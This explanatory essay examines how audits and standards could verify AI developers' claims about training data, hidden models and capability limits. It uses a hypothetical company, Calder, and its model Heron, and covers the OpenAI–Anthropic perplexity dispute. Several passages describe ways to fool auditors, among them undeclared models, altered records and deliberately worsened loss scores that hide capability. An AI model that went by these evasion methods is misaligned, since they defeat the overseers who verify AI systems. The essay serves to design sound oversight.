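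Calder could pass the first two checks with pirated novels in its data if two engineers had approved the novels in a batch labelled as forum posts. It could also fail the second check with clean data if someone forgot to sign a form.

Companies that sell cloud software already buy audits of their procedures. SOC 2, a common security audit, comes in two types. A Type I report covers whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A customer would not normally learn from either report which data trained a model.

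### What the existing standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. One of its controls requires the organisation to "define and document a process for recording the provenance of data". A certifier would look for a written process and for records showing that staff use it. The control doesn't require the certifier to compare those records with the files used in training. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. This is some evidence of orderly management, but not of what Claude was trained on.

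NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and comes with no certificate. The provision closest to the test claim calls for documentation of "test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used" in testing. Calder could thoroughly document its 1,000 dangerous requests even if it had run them on an earlier checkpoint.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives companies a way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its transparency chapter fill in a form describing how they trained a model, where the data came from, how they selected it and how much computing they used. Regulators can request the form. The code requires companies to keep this information "protected from unintended alterations", which is a good safeguard against accidents but a weak one against a company that alters its own records on purpose. The form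 also has no test for whether an entry is true, although the AI Act lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the guidelines that cover pipelines in the most detail. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell the auditor to obtain a complete list of the models a company developed or modified during the period, then "verify completeness by cross-referencing with training job logs", model repositories and deployment systems. If Calder's list had 40 models and its job logs showed 41, the auditor would have found the second Heron. The check would miss the second Heron if Calder had trained it on machines that don't feed the same logs.

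Under the same guidelines, auditors should confirm that weights and checkpoints are "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment", and look for records that link code to the model it produced. These checks are useful, but the guidelines don't specify how many models make up "a representative sample", and they leave much to the auditor's professional judgment. Auditors may also use SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports as records of independent assessment, so an auditor in a hurry could support a finding about procedures with another report's findings about procedures.

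SLSA, the grading scheme for build records, is stricter about evidence but was designed for ordinary software. At build level 3, the secret used to sign a record must not be "accessible to the environment running the user-defined build steps". A program can check the signature, so the result doesn't depend on an auditor's judgment.

| Standard | What it covers in training | Evidence | What a pass shows |
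|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process for recording where data came from | The written process and records of its use | Calder has procedures and appears to follow them |
| NIST's framework | Documentation of tests and tools | Calder's own documents | Calder has described its tests |
| EU code | Data sources, training method and computing | A completed form | Calder has made a statement to regulators |
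| Cloud Security Alliance | A complete list of models, signed weights, links from code to model | Logs, interviews and a sample of models | Calder follows its procedures, and its list matches its logs |
| SLSA build level 3 | Nothing specific to training | A signed record that the people running the build can't forge | A certain build produced the file, if the build service is honest |

None of the five sets a sample size for training data or a tolerance for reruns, so an auditor testing Calder's training claim would have to invent both.

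### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes for granted. The right-hand column below applies them to Heron as an illustration.

| Level | What the auditor does | What this could mean for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Studies a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Tests Heron and reads Calder's summary of its training |
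| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on company statements and assesses risks across the company | Interviews engineers, compares invoices with job logs and looks at models used only by staff |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, across the full range of relevant systems and processes | Chooses training segments to rerun and collects the hardware evidence directly |
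| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | Shows that Calder's records are true and that there is no second Heron |

In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the highest level in current practice. It recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's later work at Anthropic had features of AAL-2, such as interviews and access to internal figures on computing. OpenAI's four pilots probably fall between the two levels, because each covers a narrow question and OpenAI selects much of the material.

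The paper judged the two highest levels infeasible, for both organisational and technical reasons. For Heron, AAL-4 would require three things that don't exist yet: affordable reruns or proofs of training, hardware evidence that remains reliable when the suspect owns the building, and a reliable way to find undeclared processors. The paper recommended that governments, philanthropists and companies fund this research, and that the leading companies host early trials before anyone needs the results.

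An audit opinion can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those stop holding. If an auditor approved Heron on 1 March and Calder relaxed a filter on 10 March, the approval would lapse that day, whereas an annual certificate would run until the following March. An attested server could enforce the lapse, because its signed fingerprint would no longer match the one in the audit report.

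The paper also recommends that auditors define their own measurements rather than confirm the ones a company has chosen. Under American state law, auditors mostly confirm the company's measurements.

### Frameworks that companies write themselves

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The laws list subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights, but the company largely decides what to promise on each subject. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework or making a materially false statement about its risks. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement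 before passing the bill.

There is a good case for letting companies write the rules. Nobody yet knows which practices work best, and a legislature would need years to correct a bad rule. The laws also let the state enforce promises that were once voluntary. SB 53 requires developers to publish changes to their frameworks and explain the reasons for them, so outsiders can see when a company weakens a promise.

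A fixed technical rule can become outdated quickly. The only technical number in these laws is the threshold both use to define a frontier model, which is more than 10^26 training operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. Some of those models were the most capable in the world. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25. Heron took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds, so these laws would apply to Calder only if it had also trained a much larger model.

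The argument against judging each company by its own framework is that the most careful company takes on the most legal risk. Suppose Calder promises to keep a signed record for every checkpoint and loses one, while a rival promises only to keep "suitable records" and loses all of them. Calder has clearly broken its framework, but the rival can argue about what counts as suitable. Customers also can't easily compare the two frameworks, because they promise different things.

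A law could specify the claims companies must make and the evidence they must provide, but let them choose their methods. For instance, it could require Calder to publish a root for its training data but let Calder decide how to filter that data. Such a rule could fit under SB 53, which already requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. A good pipeline standard would so have some legal effect as soon as somebody published it, although a developer could respond that it doesn't use the standard.

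### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about a standard for measuring capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own scores as a first step.

To compute the score, a tester gives the model text it hasn't trained on. For each token, the tester notes the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text, takes the natural logarithm and drops the minus sign. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 47%.

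*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores too and called the loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He also pointed out that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). OpenAI uses a fixed set of text from its own codebase. On Anthropic's scale, even Claude 1 scored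 0.313 in March 2023. If the scales were the same, that model would have been far beyond the point where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

Part of the difference may come from how models divide text into tokens. Suppose Heron and a rival's model predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total score of 200. If Heron divides the passage into 250 tokens and the rival's model divides it into 320, their averages per token are 0.80 and 0.625. A limit of 0.70 would stop the rival and let Calder continue. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit per token would have made them look closer to any threshold. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they seem to be right, since dividing both totals by the 1,000 characters gives 0.20 for each model.

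Companies' use of different test data is also a fairly easy problem to fix. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. The dataset would have to be large enough to distinguish between models with similar scores. If scores on single documents vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 100 documents would have a margin of error of about 0.06, twice the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model that OpenAI had in November. With 10,000 documents, the margin would be 0.006. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its own test set is small.

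Cheating is harder to deal with, because a company near the limit would want a worse score. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give the first Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that immediately, but Kaplan lists subtler tricks, according to 机器之心, such as changing how training winds down. He adds that a worse loss costs a company almost nothing, since customers pay for the finished assistant.

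A checkable version would therefore need most of the tools from earlier sections. An attestable audit could keep the test text secret, so that Calder couldn't train Heron to do badly on it. The audit could also record the hash of Heron's weights. Calder's later training would have to start from weights with the same hash. Otherwise, Calder could submit a weak model and build on a strong one. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and possibly to train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability appears. The auditors would also need assurance that Calder had no better model elsewhere. Someone would have to rule on disputes, and Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to do so.

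Even then, the score would leave out what a model learns after pretraining. In a comparison by Kaplan that 机器之心 reports, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 against 149). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Pachocki had pointed out the gap in the score himself, and his proposal mentions "other measurements".

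Kaplan would add measures of the finished model, including a capability index. But the index in his post is Anthropic's internal version, and it compares Claude models in their best internal configuration with OpenAI's models in their public configuration. He identified the same kind of problem in OpenAI's proposal. The two companies are much closer to agreeing that they need a common measure than to letting anyone else do the measuring.

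Others already draw conclusions from these numbers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. The calculation uses scores that OpenAI measured on private text, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but a shared test would settle the question.

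### Who should write the standard

Companies know the most about their pipelines and could write a standard fastest. According to Mowshowitz, Altman presented the perplexity proposal as a way to further the companies' pledge under the White House accord to establish standards and best practices. But each company has reasons to prefer measures that suit it. OpenAI's first version would have put Anthropic closer to the limit, and Anthropic replied in favour of an index on which its own models lead. Neither company necessarily chose its measure for that reason, but a rival can hardly be expected to trust that it didn't.

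Standards bodies such as ISO involve more parties and have procedures for settling objections. They work by consensus and often take years, so a standard for pretraining could arrive after the methods had changed. Company employees also do much of the work on their committees, since few other people have both the knowledge and an employer willing to pay for their time. Governments can make a standard compulsory, but they would face the same political pressure and shortage of experts as public auditors when writing one.

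Brundage and colleagues favour a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, because it no longer trusted the accounting profession to police itself. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish those that break the standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its standards. The AI body would similarly need final government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but it could change its methods as quickly as private industry does.

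The inspections may matter more than the standards. When the PCAOB inspected selected audits in 2023, it found that in 46% of them the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these were established firms applying detailed rules to subjects they had worked on for decades. AI auditors would probably do worse at first, and without inspections nobody would know. The board also depends on political support. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the Senate dropped that part.

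In American finance, one board sets accounting rules, such as what counts as revenue, and the PCAOB decides how an auditor should check the figure. AI needs both kinds of rule, and the definitions have to come first. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, show how difficult a definition can be. They want to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, so they need a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they propose a more complicated definition because they want companies to be free to use the rest of their computing for safety work.

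A new board could begin with a smaller question, such as whether the operations that chips repeat to save memory count towards the size of a training run. Even that decision could determine which companies a law covers.
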